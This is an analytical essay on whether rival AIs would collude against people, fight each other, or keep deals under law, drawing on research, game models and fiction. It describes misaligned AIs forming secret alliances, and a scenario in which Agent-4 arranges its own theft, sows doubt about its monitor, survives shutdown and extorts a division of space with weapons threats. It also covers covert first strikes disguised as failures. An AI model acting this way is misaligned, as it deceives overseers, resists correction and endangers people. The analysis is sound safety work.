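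### Who gets to negotiate

Ruthenis considers both superrationality and a merger like the one Dai described plausible but unnecessary. Ruthenis's more general argument is that powerful parties often exploit a weaker one together even when they hate each other, because they can negotiate faster and more precisely with each other than with the weaker party.

In Ruthenis's story, two industrial nations that are old enemies both want a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers to help each side against the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the nations meet each other many times between meetings with the tribe. They work out what the tribe is planning, use its offer to bargain with each other, and trade concessions on matters the tribe has never heard of. In the end, each nation can offer the other more than the tribe can.

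Speed alone doesn't produce this result, because fast negotiators can also discover sooner that they disagree, and a rival's promise to share the land can't be relied on if the rival can break it afterwards. The deal in the story holds because the two nations have other business together, which gives both a reason to keep their word. Two AIs whose only joint project was taking power from people might have no such reason once they succeeded.

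In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses real conquests to argue that rivals may not need much trust to ally. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, on an expedition that the Spanish governor considered illegal. When a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Two years after landing, he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too. Francisco Pizarro's men conquered the Inca empire even though they fought a civil war among themselves along the way.

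European states likewise fought one another for centuries and still divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas between them. Kokotajlo infers that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another. He suggests such a conquest might look like a war between groups of people in which the winning side's AI advisers ended up in charge.

If Kokotajlo is right, people could lose even without an alliance of AIs. But the conquerors also relied heavily on divisions among the people they conquered. Tens of thousands of local warriors fought for Cortés because they resented Aztec rule. People will also have advantages at first that the Aztecs lacked, because they will have built the AIs, own the hardware they run on and be able to switch them off. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that a few case studies prove nothing about AI.

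Another of Ruthenis's readers objected that colonial history is mainly a story of competing powers, in which local peoples often took sides and some did much better than others. The Cherokee, for example, fared better than the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off by playing the colonisers against each other. The reader conceded that they generally had not, but maintained that their choice of ally had mattered.

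### Reasons for an AI to break ranks

The same reader suggested that AIs sharing some human values might instead ally with people and one another, their natural partners, and that the misaligned AIs might form a second coalition in response. The reader compared this to the Second World War, in which the Axis powers allied out of necessity and would probably have fought each other if they had won. This challenges Ruthenis's explicit assumption that none of the AIs cares about people. A single capable AI on the human side could tell people what the others were offering one another and help them check it.

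The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can keep AIs from colluding even if none of them is trustworthy. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| The plot works even if some AIs stay out | One defector can ruin the plot |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
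| Any two AIs can communicate | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others can barely observe |
| All the AIs know these circumstances | The AIs lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler thinks developers can create the conditions in the right-hand column and often have ordinary reasons to do so. A company that wants reliable answers will use several different systems to propose answers and others to look for faults in them. It may also prefer a fixed model that treats each problem separately, because such a model gives more stable results.

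If a single informer is enough to expose an alliance, a larger alliance is more likely to be exposed. If each of three AIs has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, independently of the others, the chance that all three keep it is about 86 per cent. For 20 AIs it is about 36 per cent. This calculation does not apply if the 20 are near-copies, because they will tend to all stay silent or all confess. Variety among the AIs therefore makes a leak more likely, and it also removes one of the main grounds for superrational cooperation.

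Drexler's argument covers AI systems that answer questions and propose plans, while people choose which plans to carry out. Its weakest assumption is that developers will keep to this design. The design offers much less protection if another company builds a few similar agents with long memories and free communication, and none once AIs control armies. It may also be hard to give AIs opposed goals, because a developer who can't reliably give an AI human values may be equally unable to give it a lasting wish to expose other AIs.

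People could instead pay an AI to cooperate. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer a scheming AI money or computing power if it works in good faith, admits its own misalignment or reports other AIs. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI with no legal way to pursue its goals can pursue them only in uncooperative ways, and he would let AIs own property and make contracts.

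Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have tried a small version of this. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the deals it was offered, and the researchers paid the $4,000, though the money seems to have made little difference. Claude had no plot to give up and no rival AI bidding for its help, so the result is weak evidence of what a misaligned superintelligence would accept.

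AIs also have to believe such offers. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, expects AIs to be wary of such offers because developers have a strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. Researchers often put models in simulated situations without telling them, so an AI that receives a real offer may take it for another test. Developers could earn more trust by never lying to AIs, but they would then lose many of their methods for training and testing them. It's also unclear whether a deal with one running copy of a model would bind the others.

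Misaligned AIs that ally against people must trust one another to share the gains after people have lost power, and AIs that side with people must trust people to reward them. Nobody has yet shown that either kind of trust exists. People have one advantage, because they can start building a public record now by keeping small promises to AIs, while AIs that conspire in secret can't build one.

### Three superhuman AIs and a secret treaty

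AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which both kinds of deal occur. The group, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, considers the events plausible. The scenario is reasoned fiction, not evidence, but it has to specify what each party offers and why the others believe the offer.

In early 2027, three American companies are within about a month of one another in the race to build AGI, and the Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind. In September OpenBrain, the leader, develops Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher with goals opposed to those of its makers. Agent-4 expects them to discover this, so it allows Chinese hackers to steal a copy of it.

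DeepCent gives the copy to its own AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned and practically runs the company. The two AIs form an alliance without DeepCent's staff knowing. Agent-4 provides better algorithms, and Deep-1 provides computing power and a position of influence in China. Each would prefer to cooperate only until it could seize power alone. To prevent this, they combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs into one organisation that spans all of DeepCent's work, so that neither can manage without the other. Each keeps its own goals, unlike the AIs in Dai's merger.

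In the United States, the two trailing companies merge openly to overtake OpenBrain. NeuroMorph joins the larger Elaris Labs, its shareholders receive 40 per cent of the new company, and its chief executive becomes president. The merged company keeps one main AI, Elara-3, which turns out to side with humans. People make this deal themselves, and company law presumably binds them to it.

When a memo about Agent-4's misalignment leaks, the American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 raises enough doubts about Elara-3 that human scientists find the results ambiguous. An AI that informs on another is useful only if people can tell which of the two is lying. The president eventually shuts Agent-4 down, and DeepCent freezes its own copies as a precaution, but other copies survive.

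Agent-4 then approaches several dozen governments. It offers them technology and military help to stand up to the United States, in exchange for computing power and access to their infrastructure. It promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and India, begin to use it. The off switch is supposed to keep Agent-4 to the bargain, but the governments come to depend on Agent-4 as tensions rise, and many put it in charge of their drones and missiles. They believe they are its partners but can't check what it is really doing.

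The United States makes a rival offer, setting aside 15 per cent of its AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. In return, it opens its own data centres to those countries. Its closest allies also get votes on a few of the most serious decisions. This is the most open bargain in the story because each side can check whether the other is complying.

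### Dividing the universe

By the end of November Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and the United States retaliates but avoids a wider war that might have given the two AIs their opportunity. They contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone if it shares the rest of the universe with them. If it refuses, they are prepared to use the conventional and biological weapons they have gathered.

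The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will get the other 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which accepts the deal. Other governments hear only about a treaty to control AI.

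Three quarters is a large share for the side that would probably lose a war. In Fearon's model, the most the pair can get is its chance of victory plus the other side's cost of fighting. If 10 per cent is also the pair's chance of winning an all-out war, the American side would accept this split only if it valued that cost at 65 per cent or more of the whole prize. In the scenario, it might accept so little because Elara-3 wants to prevent mass death and, like the people it represents, prefers a certain small share to a gamble. The misaligned AIs get more partly because they care less about what a war would destroy.

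Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to defeat the others, so mutual dependence can't keep the AIs to this deal. They therefore design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the public treaty and the secret division of space. Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing power, cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips, and watch closely for hidden data centres and biological weapons.

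Consensus-1 resembles Leskelä's arbitrator, but it can enforce its judgments. The AIs trust it because they designed it, though even they aren't entirely sure they gave it the right goals. Most world leaders trust it without knowing its full purpose. Decades later, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which learn too late that their own AIs had betrayed them. Humanity spreads into space under a world government led by the United States, but humans are permanently barred from three quarters of space.

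People take part in the negotiation only because Elara-3 is honest with them. If it had been misaligned too, three AIs could have divided everything among themselves, as Yudkowsky predicted. The scenario's main author admits he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He also says that the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the story, finds the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

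### The treaty in *AI 2027*

The Slowdown ending of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, also leads to a treaty between rival AIs. In that ending, OpenBrain leads the American race alone and shuts Agent-4 down without a struggle after discovering that it is misaligned. Agent-4 therefore has no chance to recruit governments or gather weapons, and it is not a party to the treaty. Kokotajlo now regards Agent-4's surrender as a flaw in the story, since an AI that capable would probably find some way to resist.

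AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario changes the number of leading companies and Agent-4's response but ends much like *AI 2027*, which surprised its main author. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one where Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He is unsure whether the resemblance reflects something real about such conflicts or only the limits of his imagination. Because he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and worked with the same team, the 2026 scenario adds little independent support for the earlier one.

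## Many rival AIs and no deals that hold

The treaties in these scenarios hold because the AIs design an enforcer they all trust. Suppose they can't. No AI can check what a rival intends, no court or arbitrator has authority over them, and each will break a promise as soon as it gains by doing so. One simple argument is that such AIs would fight until only one was left.

### Goals without an upper limit

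An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more matter, and so can one that wants as many pencils as possible, so each has a use for everything the other holds. Small differences in goals are enough to make two AIs enemies. If an update changes an AI's goal from metal paperclips to plastic ones, the old version gains nothing from a universe full of plastic paperclips. It also has little time to act before its developer replaces it.

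This matters most if taking over the world is slow. An AI that could do it within days might face no serious rival. But if an AI needs years to gather money, knowledge and influence, other AIs will appear in the meantime, and to end up in control it must defeat people and then those AIs.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the timing of an attack. Suppose there is only one powerful AI today, with a 1 per cent chance of defeating people, and that it and every AI that appears later would be equally likely to win the final war. If its chance against people doubles each year while the number of AIs grows by half, its chance of defeating people and then winning the final war rises to almost 6 per cent after seven years. By then it is certain to defeat people, and waiting longer would only add rivals, so it attacks. If instead its chance against people grows by half each year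 while the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls to about 0.4 per cent after three years, so it does best to attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail.

The AIs that improve most slowly would therefore attack first. People might see many failed attacks before any AI had a good chance of success, and developers could tighten security after each one. AIs might also report one another, since this would remove a rival and earn people's trust. If one AI came close to victory, the others would have reason to help people stop it.

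These warnings could still kill many people. An AI might even encourage a rival to carry out a limited attack, so that frightened governments would stop companies from building more AIs. AIs also might not inform on each other. METR found no agent that reported the attack on Hugging Face to outsiders in July 2026, though those agents had little to gain from one another's failure.

### A first strike in secret

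In a speculative online essay from 2025, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody argues that people might not notice a war between AIs. An AI that discovered a rival would stay hidden while it located the rival's data centres, power supplies and backups, then destroy every copy in a single strike. This might take only a cyberattack and a few raids on storage sites, whereas exterminating people would take a vast physical effort across the planet. Researchers would see an advanced system fail for no clear reason and blame its design. The winner would eventually turn on people too, because they could build another rival.

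The writer A. Nobody accepts that AIs might find ways to cooperate, but argues that one AI determined to destroy the rest would end all cooperation. The others could not be sure which AIs were hostile, so each would have to strike first.

The essay suggests looking for corrupted model weights, unexplained surges in computing or electricity use, and advanced AI projects that collapse without a technical cause, but it gives no example of such a pattern. The argument is difficult to test because the essay also predicts that the winner will disguise its attacks as ordinary failures, so finding none of these signs would hardly count against it.

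One hostile AI also doesn't force all the others to attack. A murderer in a city gives people a reason to lock their doors and support the police, but not to kill their neighbours. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* similarly compares misaligned AIs to criminals. If defence is roughly as easy as attack, or easier, and enough of the other AIs are aligned with people, they can contain a misaligned one.

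The case for striking first is much stronger when the victim cannot strike back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is about states, warns that AI could help one country build a missile shield that removes an adversary's ability to retaliate, and that leaders who fear such a monopoly on power may attack to prevent it. An AI could reduce this danger by hiding copies of itself where its rivals were unlikely to find them. A. Nobody concedes that backups make it difficult to destroy a rival completely, and suggests that the attacker would wait until it could confirm that no copies remained. If the rival were careful, the attacker might never be able to confirm this.

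### When half is better than a war

An AI can want unlimited paperclips and still accept a limited share of the universe. A war between two equally strong AIs would destroy part of what they were fighting over, so each would do better to settle for half. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that AIs in a stalemate could divide the universe according to their relative power on Earth.

Even if neither AI trusts the other's promises, the division can hold as long as each AI needs fewer resources to defend its half than the other would need to take it. Two countries separated by high mountains may stay at peace for this reason, with or without a treaty.

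The division fails if attacking takes few resources, or if one AI expects to become too weak to defend its half. It also fails if the AIs have goals like those of Dai's two, each of which gets nothing from less than 60 per cent of the universe. A stronger AI will also want more than half.

### Ten AIs and 45 pairs

War also becomes more likely as the number of AIs grows, if nothing else changes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each pair of AIs has a 2 per cent chance of going to war in any year, independently of every other pair. Two AIs make one pair, so their yearly chance of war is 2 per cent. Ten AIs make 45 pairs. The chance that all 45 stay at peace is 0.98 to the power of 45, or about 40 per cent, so the chance of at least one war is about 60 per cent. For ten AIs to be as peaceful as two, the yearly risk for each pair would have to fall to about 1 in 2,200.

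Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of numbers on four language models. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking alone and worst by doing nothing while another attacked. All the agents preferred lasting peace to a war in which everyone attacked. Each version of the game ran 80 times:

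| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there were exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that could exchange non-binding messages | 42.5% |

Adding a third agent could raise the war rate even if no agent became more aggressive, because there is one more that might attack. But this can't fully explain the increase, since Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game, yet 30 per cent of its three-agent games ended in war. In these larger games, the agents wrote more often in their reasoning about the danger that another agent would strike first.

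Agents that knew the number of rounds often reasoned backwards from the last one, and three quarters of these wars began in the first round. AIs that expected a final war with only one survivor might reason in the same way, which would make the prediction of a fight to the end partly self-fulfilling.

The messages show that talking can help even when nobody can enforce a promise. In one game, an agent proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. But the game had no defences, alliances or retaliation after an attack, and these might keep a larger group of AIs at peace.

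### Why an attacker has to worry about bystanders

Suppose three AIs each have forces worth 100. A could defeat B, but would lose 50 of its own forces and capture only 20 that it could use immediately. It would then have 70 against C's 100. A would be safer leaving B alone unless C was unable or unwilling to attack. If this fear cut each pair's yearly risk of war from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the yearly chance of any war among ten AIs would fall from 60 per cent to about 9 per cent.

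Bystanders may also act before the attacker wins. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* draws on strategy games in which several people build empires. The largest empire would normally grow fastest and overwhelm the rest, so the other players combine against it. The players usually end up in two evenly matched blocs that fight indefinitely. Members of a bloc don't have to trust each other much, because each has its own reason to stop the leader.

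According to the essay, this works better in games than it did for most of history, when communication was slow and rulers also cared about things other than relative power. But AIs could communicate almost instantly, and those that sought power above all would be more like game players than like those rulers.

Bystanders deter an attack only if they can tell who made it, so a secret first strike is more dangerous than an open one. They also may not deter an AI that can win with few losses. If A lost only 10 of its forces and captured 80, it would face C with 170 against 100. C should therefore help B from the start, but when there are many bystanders, each may leave the fighting to the others. The assumption that the pairs are independent also fails if AIs form blocs, because members may join one another's wars. Blocs may make wars less frequent, but each war could involve all ten AIs.

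### Head starts and defences

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when one AI would defeat all the others and when several would survive. Their basic model has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time is how long an AI needs, from its creation, to start acting for itself and become able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first.
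- Attack time is how long it then takes to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long it takes to prepare a defence that stops such attacks.

The leader can attack after its takeoff time plus the attack time. The second AI is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and the defence time. Takeoff time is assumed equal for both, so it makes no difference, and the leader wins if

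attack time < lag time + defence time.

If an attack takes 6 days, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 60 days behind, the leader wins easily, because its attack finishes on day 6 and the second AI's defence would not be ready until day 63. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the second AI finishes its defence on day 18 and both survive. But if a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins however small its lead.

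In cyberwarfare, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may depend on how much each side invests. An attacker with few resources needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest automated tools for finding and fixing flaws, which would also help people protect themselves against a misaligned AI.

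The basic model assumes that the leader always attacks. In later versions, each AI compares the likely results of attacking, defending and doing neither. If the leader loses nothing from a failed attack, it will attack whenever it has any chance of success. The risk of retaliation or of losing a valuable trading partner could deter it. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, since a rival may already be preparing to attack. Uncertainty about a rival's strength may discourage war when nobody is negotiating, although it can make negotiations fail.

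Having more rivals also discourages attack, because an AI that wants sole control has to defeat them all. Suppose each attack has an independent 0.7 chance of success, and a single failure leaves the attacker with nothing. Against one rival, attacking for a prize of 100 is worth 70, compared with 50 from an equal split. Against nine rivals, the chance of defeating them all is only 4 per cent, so attacking is worth 4, compared with 10 from an equal split. Even many rivals may not prevent war if attacks are more likely to succeed. With a 0.9 chance against each rival, attacking all nine is worth 39.

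The conditions that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein identify point to two different outcomes:

| Several AIs are more likely to survive | One winner is more likely |
|---|---|
| Defences are quick to build | Attacks are quicker than defences |
| The leader has a short head start | The leader has a long head start |
| A failed attack brings heavy losses | A failed attack costs little |
| No AI is sure that it leads | The leader knows that it leads |
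| There are many rivals | There are few rivals |
| A limited amount of resources satisfies each AI | Each AI always wants more |

These models leave out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the weaker AI has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. The models therefore fit a world without reliable deals and probably overstate the danger in a world with them.

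### Whether people are safer with several AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be better off with many rival AIs than with a single winner. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably won't share them, but about a tenth of the AIs in a large population would be on people's side. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

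This comparison assumes that we can infer little about one AI's alignment from another's. If developers all use the same flawed training method, every AI could be misaligned. Even if a tenth of the AIs were friendly, they might be too weak to protect anyone. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that people could permanently lose power to many AIs as well as to one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn that endless fighting could make humanity a "civilian casualty". They would prefer several AIs only if lasting conflict is sufficiently unlikely.

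Encouraging more companies to build powerful AIs might shorten the leader's head start, but it would also make it harder for people to detect dangerous systems or to decide not to build powerful ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore doubt that it would make people safer overall.

### Peace without agreements

If no AI can win without heavy losses, the rivals may settle into an armed standoff. That would spare people a war but leave them within range of the rivals' weapons, and a false alarm could start a war before any human could intervene. A bloc of AIs might protect the people who ran its power stations or supplied its hardware, but it would have less reason to do so once machines could replace them.

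A standoff on Earth also does not guarantee a balance of power in space. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that an AI strong enough to stop its rivals from launching spacecraft could take most of the universe without destroying them. Once it had settled distant regions, the others might never be able to dislodge it. Rivals that foresaw this would have a reason to fight before the first launch.

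Defence can also consume much of what AIs produce in peacetime. Suppose ten AIs each produce 100 units a year and are equally safe when each spends 10 on defence. If one raises its spending to 40 and the others match it, the balance of power is unchanged, but the group spends another 300 units a year on defence. All the AIs would gain from a limit on weapons, but none can rely on the others to respect it. People would have to compete with these defences for land, electricity and computer chips. An AI that spent part of its output on human welfare would also have less for defence and growth, so competition could weaken the AIs that people most need.

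Some trade would survive. Two AIs could exchange fuel for chips if both handed over the goods at the same time, or in instalments so small that neither would gain much by cheating. They couldn't easily lend to each other. If one AI lent another 100 units for a power station that would produce 150 units after a year, both could profit. But the borrower could keep everything, so the lender would refuse and nobody would build the station.

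People would find this kind of trade especially hard to live on. Monthly wages, savings and pensions depend on somebody keeping a promise. People who owned land or data centres could sell them for goods delivered immediately, but only once. Anyone who gave an AI a data centre in return for a lifelong income would have no way left to make it pay.

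## An AI economy under shared law

Wages, pensions and lifelong incomes become possible again if a court can make an AI keep its promises. Hanson has argued that people should care more about such enforcement than about what AIs want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future full of intelligent robots to a foreign country where one has to live. Most people choosing a country would look for one that needed their skills, sold what they liked at low prices and kept them safe from violence and theft, rather than survey its inhabitants' values.

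As long as robots are not much more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law, because capable robots make better trading partners. What robots want matters little if they get it mainly through voluntary exchange. Once robots far surpass people, people will have few skills to sell and, like pensioners who retire abroad, will depend on their neighbours' respect for property. Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

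### Living on property

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects that robots will eventually do almost all tasks better than people, so that almost all pay for work goes to robots or their owners. According to the economics website Econlib, wages in this scenario would fall to subsistence level for people and machines alike, because machines would be a cheap and nearly perfect substitute for human workers. People would still live well above subsistence because they would own land, capital and robots.

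But people who own nothing would depend on wages, and wages high enough to keep a machine running may be too low to feed a person. The shared law Hanson describes protects those who already have property. Everyone else would need a share of that property, perhaps through taxes that courts could make AIs pay.

Even people who own capital could lose influence. Suppose people and AIs each own half of all capital, which earns 20 per cent a year. People spend half of their income, while AIs reinvest all of theirs. After 30 years people own about 17 times as much as they did at the start, but their share of the total has fallen from 50 per cent to about 7. They are richer, but the law that protects them now depends largely on AIs. Hanson recognises a similar danger with large-scale immigration, since newcomers might vote to overturn the law or, if very unhappy, revolt.

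One reader asked why engineers who could make a robot value obeying the law wouldn't also give it other good values. A possible answer is that a court can also restrain a robot that doesn't value the law, since a robot that only pretends to respect property still has to pay a fine if it steals.

### If AIs have no use for courts

Dai objected that AIs might not need law to keep the peace among themselves. If they can merge into a single successor, they would have no disputes for a court to settle. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* therefore concludes that trying to preserve today's legal institutions into the AI era would "likely be futile". Dai adds that even if many people could retire comfortably, most of what the future could offer would probably be wasted.

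The objection depends on AIs being able to merge easily. If AIs can't verify what a successor will pursue, or if their owners insist on being able to shut them down, the AIs need another way to enforce their deals, and human courts already exist. Poor coordination among AIs makes war more likely when nothing else keeps the peace, but it may also give AIs a reason to maintain the law that protects people.

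AIs could run courts for themselves and ignore human claims. Colonial governments often enforced contracts among settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. Hanson's argument therefore depends on AIs using the same law for people as for one another, and their need for some law does not guarantee that they would.

AIs might respect human property because they fear the precedent that confiscating it would set. Suppose an AI owns 100 units of property and would gain 4 more if all the AIs agreed to confiscate what humans own. Weaker AIs might then have their own property confiscated. If the confiscation raised an AI's risk of losing everything by more than about 4 percentage points, it would do better to defend people's rights. The precedent is less of a deterrent if the AIs can draw a clear line between themselves and people. That line would be harder to draw if people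 and AIs owned shares in the same companies and had lent each other money.

### When an AI pays instead of taking

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the choice between trade and force, partly in reply to researchers who thought AIs would behave ethically to benefit from cooperation and trade. The model divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between them and adds up how much it values the final state of each.

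Suppose the agent does not care what happens in the region where people live. Every optimal plan then includes exploiting that region if the agent can extract more resources there than it uses up, and if those resources would let it do better elsewhere. In the paper's simplest example, each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit for a unit of energy and use that energy to turn a zero into a one. With enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all the digits in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one. If it does care about that region, it rearranges the digits to suit its own goals, which may not be what the inhabitants want.

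In the model, agents trade only when trade brings them more than force or other means would. Suppose an AI wants goods worth 100 to it, and their owner asks for 20. If taking the goods would cost 30, the AI gains 80 by paying and 70 by taking, so it pays. If taking them would cost only 5, it gains 95 by taking. The owner could still sell for 4, because the AI would then gain 96 by paying. So the cost of taking limits what people can charge, even if no AI ever steals anything.

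Law deters theft by raising its cost. Suppose an AI can steal goods worth 100 to it at a cost of 5, or buy them from the owner for 20. If a court catches one thief in ten, returns the goods and imposes a fine, theft is worth an average of 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, minus a tenth of the fine. Buying is worth 80, so any fine above 50 makes it the better choice. If the AI is skilled enough to be caught only once in a hundred thefts, the fine must exceed 1,400. No fine deters an AI that can defeat whoever comes to collect it, so the court would need the support of other AIs that also benefit from the law.

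The 2016 model largely leaves out such support, because it treats other agents as part of a predictable environment. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also notes that the model assumes a lot about how regions change and produce resources. It argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behavior when agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that we can know agents will pursue power without knowing how much they will pursue. Most people sometimes pursue money, but few would destroy a society to get more. These criticisms weaken the claim that every capable AI would rob people, but they also suggest that law should stop any AI from getting close to absolute power.

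### Why usefulness does not protect people

Economists have a well-known reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 programs or cook 100 meals, while a person can write one program or cook two meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 programs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a program. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking. If the AI trades 5 programs for each meal, it saves 5 programs per meal, and the person gets 10 programs for an hour of cooking instead of the one they could have written.

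The AI gains 10 programs an hour from this arrangement. But the person also uses land and energy. If the AI could write another 50 programs an hour with that land and energy, it would gain more by taking them than by buying the meals. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the AI would gain more by trading than by stealing.

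An AI economy under shared law does not guarantee people a wage they can live on, since machines may bid up the price of the land that grows their food. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that even an AI with access to plentiful energy in space would gain from stripping the Earth, unless doing so used more resources than it yielded.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

Hanson wants the law to protect people from AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want it to protect AIs from people as well. At present an AI is the property of the company that built it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the state would back the company. An AI that foresees this has reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein describe the result with the following payoffs:

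| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side for good. People can attack just by shutting the AI down or retraining it. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so each ends up with a payoff of 1,000 when both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

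Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to lose everything. A legal right not to be shut down would not help much either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and people would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

Contracts are different because both sides can gain. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A treaty not to attack would be too large for a court to enforce, because the loser of a war would not survive to sue. But a court could enforce millions of small exchanges, and together these might make peace worth more than winning a war. AIs would also need the right to own what they earned and to sue anyone who damaged it. Companies already have all these rights without being human. Salib and Goldstein see no need to give AIs political rights such as the vote.

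Some invented figures illustrate what the proposal could achieve. Suppose future trade is worth another 3,000 to each side, so that lasting peace is worth 6,000, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5,000. Contracts then remove the temptation to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking than by doing nothing, so peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to choose it too.

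Both sides also have to value the trade. If it is worth 3,000 to people but only 1,000 to the AI, peace brings the AI 4,000 and it prefers to attack. If people foresee this, they attack too, even though they had much to gain from peace. This requirement seems to be the proposal's greatest weakness over the long term, because people may have less and less to offer. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for longer than many expect. Their model covers only AIs that have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict.

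The model also treats humanity as one player and lets each side choose only once, between war and peace. In reality, an AI would deal with particular companies and governments, which have different interests and many options short of war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve.

Another worry is that AIs would use their rights to grow rich and powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could then punish it for violence or fraud. This works only while somebody can enforce the penalty. AIs could also grow rich without breaking any law, as in the earlier example of reinvested income, where they ended up with 93 per cent of all capital.

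People can also harm themselves through deals they accept freely. They make predictable mistakes, and an AI that understood these well could keep finding offers that people would accept and later regret. Courts already cancel some contracts made through fraud or undue pressure. To protect people from a much more capable negotiator, courts would have to recognise manipulation that the victim had not noticed.

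### When bargaining costs almost nothing

AIs would also make contracts with one another. Wyse and colleagues mention a 2025 paper by Peyman Shahidi and other economists on a possible "Coasean singularity", in which AI agents make it so cheap to reach agreements that they can tailor an efficient one to each case. The agents could find partners, negotiate and draft terms for deals that are now too small to be worth the trouble.

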